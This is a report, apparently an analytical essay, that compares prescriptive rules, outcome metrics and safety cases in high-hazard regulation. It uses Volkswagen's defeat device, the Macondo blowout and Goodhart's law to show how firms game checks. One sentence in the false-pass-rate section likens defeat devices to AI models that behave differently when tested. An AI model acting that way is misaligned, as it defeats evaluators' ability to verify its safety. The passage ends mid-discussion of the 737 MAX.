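# Prescriptive Rules, Outcome Metrics and Safety Cases Compared for Resistance to Gaming

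## The three forms of safety regulation

Governments use binding safety regulation to try to stop hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation, from killing people or doing very large damage. A regulator can tell a firm what to do (prescriptive rules), hold it to measured results (outcome metrics), or make it argue with evidence that its system is safe enough (safety cases). Under any of these, a firm can comply on paper while the danger stays high. This report compares how hard each form makes that and how much expertise each requires of the regulator. Engineers have argued about these questions for decades, and lawmakers now face them again with the most capable AI models.

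### One well under three commands

The worst hazard at an offshore oil well, for example, is a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas that can ignite and destroy the rig above. When the operator (the firm that runs the hazardous system) finishes with a well, it must seal the hole, usually with cement plugs.

A *prescriptive rule* is a binding command to use a named device, design, procedure or test. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *How must I permanently plug a well?* (2013) requires wells with steel casing in US waters to have a cement surface plug at least 150 feet long, with its top no more than 150 feet below the mud line (the sea floor). The operator must also test certain deeper plugs, either by resting at least 15,000 pounds of pipe on them or by applying at least 1,000 pounds per square inch of pump pressure and losing no more than 10 percent of it in 15 minutes.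 The June 2026 text of the Code still refers operators to this section. An inspector can check such a rule with a well diagram and a test record, but it leaves some room for judgement. If the operator plans to re-enter the well, the top of the plug may lie up to 1,000 feet below the mud line, and, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, the regulator may consider other arrangements for subsea wells case by case.

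An *outcome metric* is a measured result, such as an accident, leak or injury rate, by which a regulator judges a firm's safety. For the well, a hypothetical regulator might allow no more than two gas leaks a year above a certain size and leave the choice of cement, valves and maintenance to the operator. It might count leaks instead of blowouts because most operators will go many years without a blowout, whether they are careful or lucky. A leak count is a *precursor indicator*, a tally of smaller events thought to precede major accidents. Norway's offshore regulator weights reported gas leaks, fires and well-control incidents and combines them into a single precursor indicator of major-accident risk. It uses this indicator to follow trends and does not set a limit on it.

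A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Here the operator would argue that a blowout is sufficiently unlikely. It would list the ways oil or gas could enter the well, name the barriers against each, supply test results for those barriers, and explain who maintains them and what the crew will do if one fails. In Britain the operator must also show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing them further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. The operator still specifies the depth of the cement plug, but now it chooses the depth and has to defend it. It may also cite a low leak count as evidence.

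### Means or ends, micro or macro

People use the everyday terms for these forms inconsistently. The US pipeline regulator asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" regulation. For the resulting report, the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a committee of 14 heard regulators and firms describe the same regulation as risk-based, goal-based, principle-based, management-based and performance-based. The committee dropped the labels and classified regulations by two criteria.

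Safety regulations differ in two ways, which together give four types. The first is whether they are means-based, requiring an action, or ends-based, requiring a result. The second is whether they are micro-level or macro-level. A micro-level regulation targets a single contributor to the harm or a single step toward it, while a macro-level regulation directs the firm's attention to the ultimate problem. The committee gave examples of each of the four types.

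| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at a defined interval; build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to a certain level; show that a building's occupants can all get out in a designated time; make an electrical component that passes a shock test |
| **Macro** | Analyse threats and risks; set up and carry out a safety management programme; revise the plan at regular intervals | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; design and maintain a facility to prevent releases of hazardous substances; avoid a transport accident |

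The cement-plug rule is a micro-means rule. In the regulations, it comes directly after a micro-ends command that requires plugs to isolate the oil and gas zones, protect freshwater aquifers and keep fluids from migrating up the well. The operator must both achieve those results and follow the prescribed method.

An outcome metric belongs in the right-hand column, but its row depends on which harm the regulator ultimately wants to prevent. A limit on gas leaks is micro-ends if the aim is to prevent explosions, because a leak is only one step towards an explosion, but macro-ends if the aim is to prevent pollution, because the leak is itself the harm. A limit on blowouts or deaths would be macro-ends in either case. Most existing macro-ends commands are general duties and liability laws, which take effect largely after the harm. The Transportation Research Board doubts that they are enough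 for catastrophes, partly because bankruptcy and insurance limit how much a firm can lose.

The safety case falls under macro-means, although British officials describe their offshore regime as "goal-setting". The British safety case regulations require the operator to analyse its major hazards, plan how to control them and then act on the plan. They set no maximum number of incidents, so an operator does not break them merely by having an accident. The accident may lead the regulator to ask whether the operator's risk management was as rigorous as the regulations require, and the operator may be liable under some other law.

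### Why "performance-based" is a misleading label

"Performance-based" appears in two cells of the committee's list of common labels. It can mean a micro-ends regulation such as an emissions limit, which is how most of the committee's members had understood it. It can also mean a *management-based rule*, which requires a firm to run a risk-management system but lets the firm decide its content. Two US regulators use the label in this second sense for programmes that do not require firms to have fewer accidents. The pipeline regulator applies it to its integrity management programmes, under which operators must find and repair defects in their pipes. The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, applies it to the safety and environmental management systems that it has required since the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

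Many of the committee's members began the study believing that these programmes required certain safety outcomes, and had to correct themselves. The Transportation Research Board offers two explanations for the confusion. Management-based rules are easy to mistake for true performance standards because both give firms flexibility. Politicians also like the word "performance", while "prescriptive" is close to an insult. Cary Coglianese, a member of the committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, add in The Regulatory Review that catastrophes are so rare that a firm could hardly demonstrate a lower risk of one, even if the law required it.

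The mistake matters because someone who hears that a regime is performance-based will assume that the firm answers for its results, and may see little need to look closely at its methods. Under a management-based rule, the firm answers only for its methods, so the regulation does very little if nobody examines them.

### The duty to persuade

A safety case regime adds further requirements to a management-based rule. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) lists five features of a mature regime. The operator manages its hazards within a set framework, has to argue its case to the regulator, involves its workers and owes a general duty of care, and the regulator is both skilled and independent.

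In his view, the United States already had the hazard-management framework, both in its onshore process industries and, after the Macondo blowout that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, offshore, but it did not require operators to argue their case to a regulator. US operators had to analyse their hazards and write plans, but no regulator judged the plans before work began. In a safety case regime, the operator must explain to the regulator how it looked for hazards, how it assessed the risks and why it chose one control over another. The installation may not operate unless the regulator accepts the case.

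The four-cell scheme has no place for prior approval. The Transportation Research Board treats approval as a way of enforcing a regulation, not as part of its design, so safety cases and ordinary management systems fall in the same cell. That is sensible for a general taxonomy, but it hides a difference that is important for studying gaming, the practice of meeting a requirement's form while leaving the risk high. Under an ordinary management system, a firm can file a borrowed plan and wait for an auditor. It should find such a plan harder to defend to a specialist who can reject it, although that depends a good deal on the specialist. Hopkins warns that acceptance becomes a rubber stamp unless the regulator has a high level of expertise.

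The general duty of care shifts the burden further onto the company. Hopkins illustrates this with a dispute over the BP refinery at Texas City. In late 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed new fines of $87 million, partly because existing pressure-relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice and that existing valves at most US refineries did not meet it either. Under a duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, BP would have had to show that it had done everything reasonable about the valves, whether or not the standard was binding.

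### Who uses which form

Britain requires a safety case before it approves a new nuclear, defence or rail system. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. US nuclear licensing has relied more on detailed federal criteria for design and operation, although applicants must also submit a safety analysis. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a study for the British government, cites the presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which concluded that the regulatory system had produced "rule-following automatons".

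The contrast is similar offshore. Britain introduced safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The US still relies mostly on micro-level technical regulations, many taken from more than 100 industry standards, and added the management-system requirement in October 2010.

Aviation uses different forms of regulation for different activities. To certify a new aircraft, authorities check its design against detailed airworthiness standards. Some of these standards require specific features, and others require a capability, such as evacuating a full airliner within 90 seconds. Airlines must also run safety management systems, which is a management-based requirement. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) urges the industry to move on to safety cases before a disaster forces the change, but concedes that preparing and analysing them would be costly for airlines and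 regulators.

These labels describe the dominant approach, and Decker found that regulators rarely apply any approach in its pure form. US pipeline regulation shows the usual mixture. Operators must fit cathodic protection, a low electric current that keeps steel from corroding (micro-means). They must keep the pressure under a maximum that they calculate from a set formula, but may choose the steel and wall thickness that go into the formula (micro-ends). They must also write their own programme for preventing damage by excavators, because the danger differs between a farm and a suburb (macro-means).

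Safety case regimes are also mixed. British offshore law requires a safe means of evacuation for workers, and its code of practice specifies enclosed lifeboats with places for 150 percent of the people on board, unless the operator can justify an alternative. An operator that follows the code has complied with the law. The Transportation Research Board also noticed that operators often argue that they have controlled a risk by promising to follow a detailed industry standard. Much of a safety case can therefore consist of prescriptive rules that the operator has chosen. This makes national comparisons difficult. If British platforms turned out to be safer than American ones, the reason might be the safety case, the lifeboat code or how inspectors work.

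### How little research there is

Decades of experience have not settled which form of regulation works best. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of the 2018 report, concludes that claims about the advantages and disadvantages of each type are "too often anecdotal" and that there is little systematic research on their effectiveness. The main obstacle is that major accidents are rare, so a long period without one may reflect effective regulation or just luck. Precursor data are of limited help. Norway's weighted indicator implied that the risk of a major offshore accident had fallen by about half in a decade, but this is a trend in one country, with no comparison group, and it depends on the weights. The National Academies caution that such data may be too loosely tied to major accidents to support enforceable limits. British and Norwegian officials, firms and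 unions all told the committee that their regimes had lowered the risk, but all admitted that they could not easily measure the reduction.

Later work has not filled the gap. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York and so have reason to want them vindicated, describe the evidence for their value as poor. The main study of effectiveness they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They take seriously the view that engineers would do more good by putting the same effort into writing and following strict standards for each industry. They also point out that most other safety activities have never been properly tested either, so the weak evidence does not count against safety cases in particular.

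Anyone comparing the three forms therefore has to rely mostly on reasoning about how each one works and on the findings of accident inquiries. Inquiries describe in detail what an operator wrote, what a regulator accepted and what was physically wrong. But because they follow failures, they give little idea of how often the same form of regulation prevented a failure.

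## What gaming means and how to measure resistance to it

An accident inquiry may find that an operator's paperwork satisfied the regulator even though its plant was dangerous. The operator may have planned this, not cared, or made a mistake that nobody noticed. *Paper compliance* covers all three cases, while *gaming* is a narrower term.

### Gaming and its neighbours

*Gaming* is a deliberate response to a requirement in which the operator meets its form but leaves the risk high. *Reactivity and the Dialectics of Performance Measurement* therefore borrows the phrase "reactive subversion" for it.

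The operator of the offshore well is gaming the rule if it pours a plug of the required length from cheap cement, knowing that the plug will hold pressure for the 15-minute test but crack within a few years. If the operator skips the test and records a pass, it commits fraud, which is lying to obtain approval. Pouring exactly 150 feet of sound cement is minimal compliance, and the well is as safe as the rule was meant to make it. Leaving the cement to a contractor and never checking the mix is neglect. It is an honest error if competent engineers choose the cement with care, but it weakens in the heat of the well in a way that nobody had foreseen.

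The line between gaming and minimal compliance depends on the requirement's purpose. *Good Faith and Law Evasion* (UCLA Law Review) points out that penalties give people a reason to change their conduct and a guide to which changes will escape punishment. Sometimes the result is deterrence. But the law has failed if the new conduct undermines its purpose as much as the old conduct did, as when an operator replaces a plug that is too short with one that is too brittle.

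The line between gaming and fraud is harder to draw, because a firm can do both at once.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

To sell a diesel car in the United States, Volkswagen needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and California required its own. The application included results from a standard laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen later admitted in a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that its engineers had written software to recognise this pattern. Their supervisors had realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter limits due in 2007 and still attracted enough buyers. The software ran the emission controls properly during a test but cut them back on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

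In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software better at detecting tests by adding the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version when existing cars came in for maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement. By 2015, the group had sold about 585,000 vehicles with defeat devices in the United States.

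The software fits the definition of gaming because the cars met the numerical limit in the prescribed test while the pollution that the limit targeted stayed high. But US law also required manufacturers to describe every device that altered the emission controls. It banned *defeat devices*, which weaken the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason such as protecting the vehicle from damage. Volkswagen hid the software and certified that its cars complied, which was fraud. It pleaded guilty to three felonies, including conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

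Firms can also game a test without hiding a device. European fuel-consumption tests gave carmakers wide latitude in preparing the car. In *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, Reynaert and Sallee (2016) cite press reports of test cars with special low-resistance tyres, no mirrors and tape over the seams in the bodywork. In a case closer to Volkswagen's, manufacturers of American truck engines in the 1990s programmed them to meet the limits at the speeds and loads of the test and to pollute more on long stretches of open road (Coglianese and Nash, *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*). The engines emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million after the EPA sued in 1998.

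Courts do not agree on where unlawful gaming begins. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample diesel cars from five manufacturers. *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026), from the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, reports the judge's holding that a defeat device must detect the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*, she said that claimants could not win just by showing that the controls worked less well outside the test conditions. The claimants' solicitors, Leigh Day (2026), counted three cars with prohibited devices, said that the ruling departed from the law in much of Europe, and intend to appeal.

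The US definition of a defeat device depends mainly on what the device does in normal driving, while the English definition depends mainly on its purpose. Under the English definition, a car can pass its test, pollute heavily on the road and contain no defeat device. That definition would be a poor measure of whether the regulation worked, because the exhaust is just as harmful whatever the manufacturer intended, though it may be a fair way to decide who owes damages.

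### What a regulator can tell from documents

A regulator that sees only documents often cannot tell gaming, neglect, error and real safety apart. Volkswagen's applications contained what an honest manufacturer's would have: passing test results, a description of the engine and a signed statement that the company had followed good engineering practice.

The regulators struggled even after they had better evidence. In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had tested three diesel cars on the road and found that two of them emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount. California's regulator ran further tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. The company's engineers blamed driving patterns and technical faults and offered software fixes, which made gaming look like honest error. In March 2015 the regulator approved new 3.0-litre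 models after Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi falsely assured it that they did not have the problem. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that some of the 2.0-litre cars controlled emissions differently on the rollers than on the road. Volkswagen still denied on 2 November that its 3.0-litre engines contained forbidden software, and Audi admitted to a defeat device in them only on 19 November.

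A bad document does not prove deceit either. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, missed a fatal fire hazard through neglect. A hazard missed through neglect is as dangerous as one hidden on purpose, so a comparison of the three forms of regulation has to count all paper compliance, deliberate or not. The cause still affects which remedy will work, since a larger fine may discourage gaming but cannot prevent an error that nobody knows about.

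### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors for their pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and it took an outside evaluator to uncover this.

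Campbell also thought people were right to trust Chicago's census figures more than its vote counts, even though the vote counts had far more elaborate safeguards. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. Norway's indicator of offshore risk, which has no limit attached to it, is probably gamed less for the same reason.

Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, but the European fuel tests provide firmer evidence. Before 2007, the fuel ratings appeared on consumer labels, but no European policy depended directly on them. The European Union then announced carbon limits for cars, and several countries tied car taxes to the ratings. Reynaert and Sallee compared the official figures with the fuel use of more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over 12 years. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars released before these policies,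 but exceeded 50 percent for the 2014 models. About 65 percent of the improvement in the official figures was false. The test procedure was the same throughout and the gap was similar for all carmakers, so the higher stakes are the most likely explanation.

Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways this can happen. They imagine a regulator that cannot observe its true goal, *G*, and so accepts anything that scores above a threshold on a substitute measure, *M*.

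In the *regressional* variant, the measure is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for good luck. If real safety and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an operator that scores ten points above average can be expected to be only five points safer than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The problem is most serious for outcome metrics, because luck strongly affects counts of rare events.

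In the *extremal* variant, a measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions, but selecting on the measure leads to conditions where it does not. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. Prescriptive rules are vulnerable because an operator searching for the cheapest design that satisfies a rule may arrive at one unlike any the rule's writers had seen.

In the *causal* variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link. Suppose that platforms with frequent safety meetings have fewer fires, but only because good managers both hold meetings and maintain their equipment. If the regulator makes weekly meetings compulsory, every platform will hold them, but the badly maintained ones will still have more fires. Both prescriptive and management-based rules carry this risk.

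Only the *adversarial* variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant link to Campbell's law, involves another party whose aims differ from the regulator's, so the others can arise without bad faith. The adversarial variant threatens all three forms of regulation. Volkswagen could design its software around a published test. Under a safety case regime, the operator chooses its evidence and may already know what the regulator finds convincing. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The objection is fair for regulation, because the category covers both taping over car seams and falsifying records.

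The damage also depends on how wrong the measure can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. Long tails, where very large discrepancies are not negligibly rare, favour the strong form. Major-accident risk may well have such a tail, because a low leak count could be slightly misleading about most platforms but disastrously misleading about one.

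### The false-pass rate

One way to measure resistance to paper compliance is the *false-pass rate*, the probability that a regulator using a given form of regulation accepts an unsafe system. It includes gaming, neglect and error. The public is more interested in the chance that an accepted installation is unsafe, which also depends on how many unsafe ones apply. If *p* is the share of installations that are unsafe, *f* the false-pass rate and *s* the share of safe installations that pass, then Bayes' theorem gives:

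chance that an accepted installation is unsafe = *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

The figures in this example are invented and do not represent any of the three forms of regulation. Of 1,000 installations, 100 are unsafe. The regulator accepts 855 (95 percent) of the 900 safe ones.

| False-pass rate | Unsafe installations accepted | All installations accepted | Chance that an accepted one is unsafe |
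|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85 | 940 | 9.0% |
| 60% | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |
| 20% | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |

Ten percent of installations are unsafe before review. At a false-pass rate of 85 percent, 9 percent of the accepted ones are still unsafe, so approval is almost no evidence of safety. At a rate of 20 percent, approval lowers the risk that an installation is unsafe by more than three quarters. Yet the strictest regulator in the table rejects only 65 more installations per thousand than the laxest, so an outsider who knew only the rejection rates could easily miss the difference.

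A regulator could cut its false-pass rate to zero by rejecting everything, which is why the example holds the treatment of safe installations constant. A low rate is also less reassuring in an industry with many unsafe installations. If 30 percent of installations were unsafe, a false-pass rate of 20 percent would leave 8.3 percent of the accepted ones unsafe, almost as high a share as under the laxest regulator in the table.

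Repeating a check does not help when the same weakness defeats it every time. Volkswagen's cars could have passed the standard test a hundred times, and the same problem arises with AI models that behave differently when tested. The regulator needs enough expertise to think of a different check. The trade site EHS Daily Advisor reported that after the scandal the EPA began screening cars with random variations on the standard test and with new driving patterns, and that it caught at least one other manufacturer. Coglianese and Nash argue that the EPA could have anticipated Volkswagen's method from its own case against the truck-engine makers.

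### When gaming pays

The false-pass rate does not explain why a firm would try to game a requirement in the first place. For an operator that cares only about money, gaming pays when:

cost of faking + (chance of being caught × penalty) < cost of real safety

Suppose, again with invented figures, that faking costs $1 million, real safety costs $50 million and the penalty is $300 million. Gaming pays if the chance of being caught is below about 16 percent. If the operator can lose only $100 million before going bankrupt, gaming pays at any chance below 49 percent. An operator may also lose its own plant in an accident. That expected loss adds to the cost of gaming, but it will be small if the accident is unlikely or if other people suffer most of the harm.

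Volkswagen had a good deal to gain from the software. Audi's larger engines needed a urea solution to clean their exhaust, and using enough of it would have required a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent servicing. The software avoided these drawbacks without customers' knowledge, which made the cars much easier to sell. In April 2014 employees briefed a supervisor on the fines per vehicle that the company might face if regulators found the software, and the concealment continued. By July 2026 Volkswagen had paid more than 32 billion euros in penalties, Gulf News reported. The decision turned out very badly for the company, so the condition has to refer to what the people in charge believe at the time. They may also expect to benefit from the profits themselves and leave shareholders to pay the penalty.

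Customers may not punish gaming either, so the regulator has to do most of the detection. In Reynaert and Sallee's model, faking an improvement is cheaper than making one, and some of the saving reaches buyers as lower prices. They simulated a rule requiring 5 percent better fuel economy and found that gaming left buyers about 200 euros per car better off than honest compliance, before counting the harm from emissions. The published version, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021), finds that buyers gain even when they believe the false ratings.

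Expertise affects both terms on the left-hand side. A knowledgeable regulator is more likely to catch a fake, and faking costs more because the operator must prepare something that will survive informed questions. Heavier penalties are a poor substitute. If the chance of being caught in the example were 1 percent, the penalty would have to reach $4.9 billion before honesty became cheaper. But an expert regulator also needs access. California's regulator could ask Volkswagen pointed questions only after somebody had measured the cars on the road.

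### Why accident inquiries cannot rank the forms

Where a regulator must approve an installation before it operates, every legally operating installation that has an accident has already been approved. An inquiry will therefore find that the regulator approved an unsafe installation, whether the false-pass rate is 85 percent or 20 percent. Calculating the rate also requires counting the unsafe installations that the regulator rejected or made the operator fix. In the earlier example, the strictest regulator stops 80 of these, but they cause no accidents, so usually nobody holds an inquiry into them.

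Counting accidents does not solve the problem. Suppose two countries have 100 installations each, ten of them unsafe, and each unsafe installation that operates has a 1 percent chance of a major accident every year. The country with the 85 percent false-pass rate would still have about a 43 percent chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with 82 percent for the country with the 20 percent rate. It would be unsurprising if neither had an accident in that time, and the laxer regulator could easily take this as proof of success. Real countries also differ in the age of their installations, the difficulty of the work and the honesty of their operators.

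Inquiries can also mistake a common defect for a cause. If investigators find an out-of-date hazard analysis after an explosion, they need to know how common the same defect is at plants that did not explode, but they seldom inspect those plants in the same detail.

An inquiry can still prove that a dangerous installation can satisfy a particular form of regulation, and show step by step how one did. To compare how often this happens under different forms of regulation, researchers would need a sample that wasn't selected for failures. The Dutch fuel records were such a sample, because they covered ordinary cars in daily use. For major hazards, a regulator could have other engineers plant serious flaws in files, then count how many its assessors missed.

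## Prescriptive rules: how compliance and danger can coexist

Prescriptive rules resist gaming better than their reputation suggests. An inspector can often check compliance by looking, as with the length of a cement plug. The operator has little discretion, so it gains nothing by arguing that a shorter plug would do. The regulator can prove a violation without showing that anybody was in danger. At Texas City, BP defended its relief valves by arguing that the standard was only a recommended practice, which would not have worked against a binding rule.

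A good rule also preserves what engineers learned from earlier failures, often at other companies. A crew can place a plug near the sea floor, and an inspector can check it, without knowing why it belongs there, so rules suit regulators with few experts. Rules also guard against neglect, since an operator that has never thought about the depth of its plug still has to follow the limit.

Detailed standards have a good record in aviation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports an international team's examination of the aircraft's certification after two fatal crashes, but its covering letter still gives the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification process a major share of the credit for the safety of airliners. Over five years, airlines worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and in the United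 States only one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. The FAA commissioned the review, and pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to this record, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the rules, but they suggest that few badly unsafe designs reach service.

### Five routes to paper compliance

An operator can obey every applicable rule and still run a dangerous installation. Sometimes no rule covers the hazard, or the rule that does was written for older technology, so a deepwater well need only meet requirements that made sense in shallow water. A regulator may also grant an exemption for an "equally safe" alternative that is actually less safe.

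Because many rules apply only to certain categories of equipment or failure, operators also have a reason to argue for the category with the lightest requirements. When a rule requires a test, the regulator usually reads a report instead of repeating the test, so a mistake or a lie in one report can affect every installation that relies on it.

Gaps and outdated rules are failures of the people who write the rules, and an operator can benefit from them without doing anything. Exemptions, classifications and accepted test reports all depend on somebody's judgement, so the operator has a chance to persuade the regulator. Fixed rules were supposed to remove that chance.

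### Macondo: an exemption in 90 minutes

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, the rig sank and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped, according to GPO's notice for *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential inquiry. BP was the operator, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. The crew had finished drilling and was closing the well temporarily so that a smaller rig could later prepare it for production.

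At BP's Macondo well, cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out, and the weight of a column of heavy drilling mud above it pushed back against the pressure in the rock. US rules also required a second cement plug higher up, with its top no more than 1,000 feet below the sea floor. BP wanted a 300-foot plug with its base 3,300 feet below the sea floor, which put its top 2,000 feet deeper than the rules allowed. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, gives the reason. BP planned to fit a lockdown sleeve, a device that fastens the steel lining of the well to the wellhead, as the last step. Fitting it took 100,000 pounds of force, which BP meant to produce by hanging about 3,000 feet of pipe underneath, so the plug had to be deep enough to leave room for the pipe.

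The depth mattered because BP also preferred to set the plug in seawater. The crew therefore had to replace 3,300 feet of mud with much lighter seawater before it could pour the plug. Engineers estimate the pressure of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch, by multiplying its density in pounds per gallon by its height in feet and by 0.052. The mud weighed about 14.5 pounds per gallon and the seawater 8.6, so the loss of pressure was:

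0.052 × (14.5 − 8.6) × 3,300 ≈ 1,000 pounds per square inch

A plug of the same length at the legal limit would have had its base at 1,300 feet, and the loss would have been about 400 pounds per square inch. BP's specialist in lockdown sleeves had recommended roughly that depth, with heavier pipe to supply the force, so in this case the rule was close to good engineering advice.

On 16 April, BP asked the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the offshore regulator, for an exemption. The National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* counted 40 words of justification. BP wrote that the depth would reduce the chance of damage where the sleeve had to seal, that the closure was only temporary, and that it had lengthened the plug to compensate for the depth. MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

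The regulations allowed alternatives only if they were at least as safe as the normal requirement. The official who decided had spoken to BP and thought it useful to fit the sleeve at this stage, but he admitted having no training or expertise in the device. Nobody at MMS considered how many barriers the well would have, whether the crew could set the plug in mud, whether the blowout preventer (a stack of emergency valves on the sea floor) would be open, or whether BP could fit the sleeve in some other way. The extra length of the plug did not address the main danger, because a plug gives no protection until it is set, and the well blew out before the crew set it.

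BP's engineers had doubted that MMS would approve the request. Several experienced people told investigators they had never seen a plug so deep, and a poll of 25 Transocean rigs found that crews replaced mud to an average depth of only 150 feet below the sea floor. An official who asked how unusual the request was would have had reason to examine it more closely.

### What the other rules missed

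The exemption did not cause the blowout by itself. The cement at the bottom of the well failed, and the crew misread a *negative-pressure test*, in which workers lower the pressure inside a well to see whether anything flows in. BP had told MMS that it would perform this test, but no rule required it, and no rule or industry standard explained how to interpret it. The rules also did not mention foamed cement, the nitrogen-filled mixture that BP used, or require the operator to report laboratory tests of its cement. Three of Halliburton's four tests had indicated that the foam was unstable.

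Most MMS rules applied to all offshore wells regardless of depth, and officials had become used to granting exemptions so that deepwater rigs could operate. BSEE's *APD Departures at the Macondo Well Granted by MMS* lists ten exemptions for the well, nine of which MMS approved on one day in May 2009. Most concerned tests of the blowout preventer. The Chief Counsel found the reduced test pressures consistent with industry practice, and MMS did refuse a request to delay a test in March 2010. But once a rule no longer fits the technology, exemptions become routine, and officials may give a dangerous request no more attention than a harmless one.

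MMS did not enforce some of its simplest rules either. One required cement to reach at least 500 feet above the highest layer of oil or gas. BP designed for exactly 500 feet, half of what its internal guidelines called for. Officials said this was the only cementing requirement they routinely policed, yet BP's applications omitted the height of that layer, so they could not have checked compliance properly. Three applications also listed far too little cement to meet the requirement, and MMS approved all three. BP planned to pump more than twice the volume listed.

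Rules that are easy to check have an advantage only if someone checks them. Another rule required the rig's owner to take the blowout preventer apart for inspection every three to five years, but major parts were last certified in 2000. MMS inspectors visited the rig on 1 April 2010 and reported nothing, perhaps because this item was not on their checklist.

A regulator that sees its job as checking compliance with rules may also ignore dangers that its own staff notice. Some MMS officials recognised risks in the Macondo design but did not suggest changes, because they thought their role was to check compliance. One explained that if he recommended a design and it later caused trouble, he might be blamed.

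Macondo therefore involved one waived rule and several missing ones, with little sign of gaming. BP disclosed the plug's depth, and the National Commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly accepted more risk to save money. The 500-foot design only just met a rule that set too low a standard.

Outcome metrics would not have revealed the danger, because the rig had a good injury record. A safety case might have done better, because BP would have had to list its barriers, and a competent assessor might have noticed that for several hours there would be only one. But BP's plan for closing the well went through four versions between 12 and 20 April, apparently without any formal risk assessment, so a safety case that the regulator had accepted before drilling would have described an earlier plan.

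Britain and Norway both have goal-setting regimes, but these did not prevent the same mistake in the North Sea four months earlier. A crew on another Transocean rig tested its only barrier, declared the test a success and began replacing heavy fluid with seawater. The barrier failed and mud shot onto the rig floor. The crew closed the well in time, and goal-setting regulation may have helped them do so.

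The National Academies committee that studied the Macondo blowout argued that prescriptive rules always lag behind technology, and it welcomed the new requirement for management systems. But it also wanted a rule requiring operators to get the regulator's explicit approval at critical points, such as after cementing and after testing the barriers. This is the most promising remedy for Macondo because somebody who was not trying to finish the job would have seen the test results. It would have worked only if that person understood the results better than the crew did.

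The Chief Counsel was more sceptical, and warned that adding a rule after every accident "ensures staying behind the curve". That is a fair objection to relying on new rules alone, but it applies less to the plug-depth rule, which already existed and needed only an official willing to apply it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: the power of a label

Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. It had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

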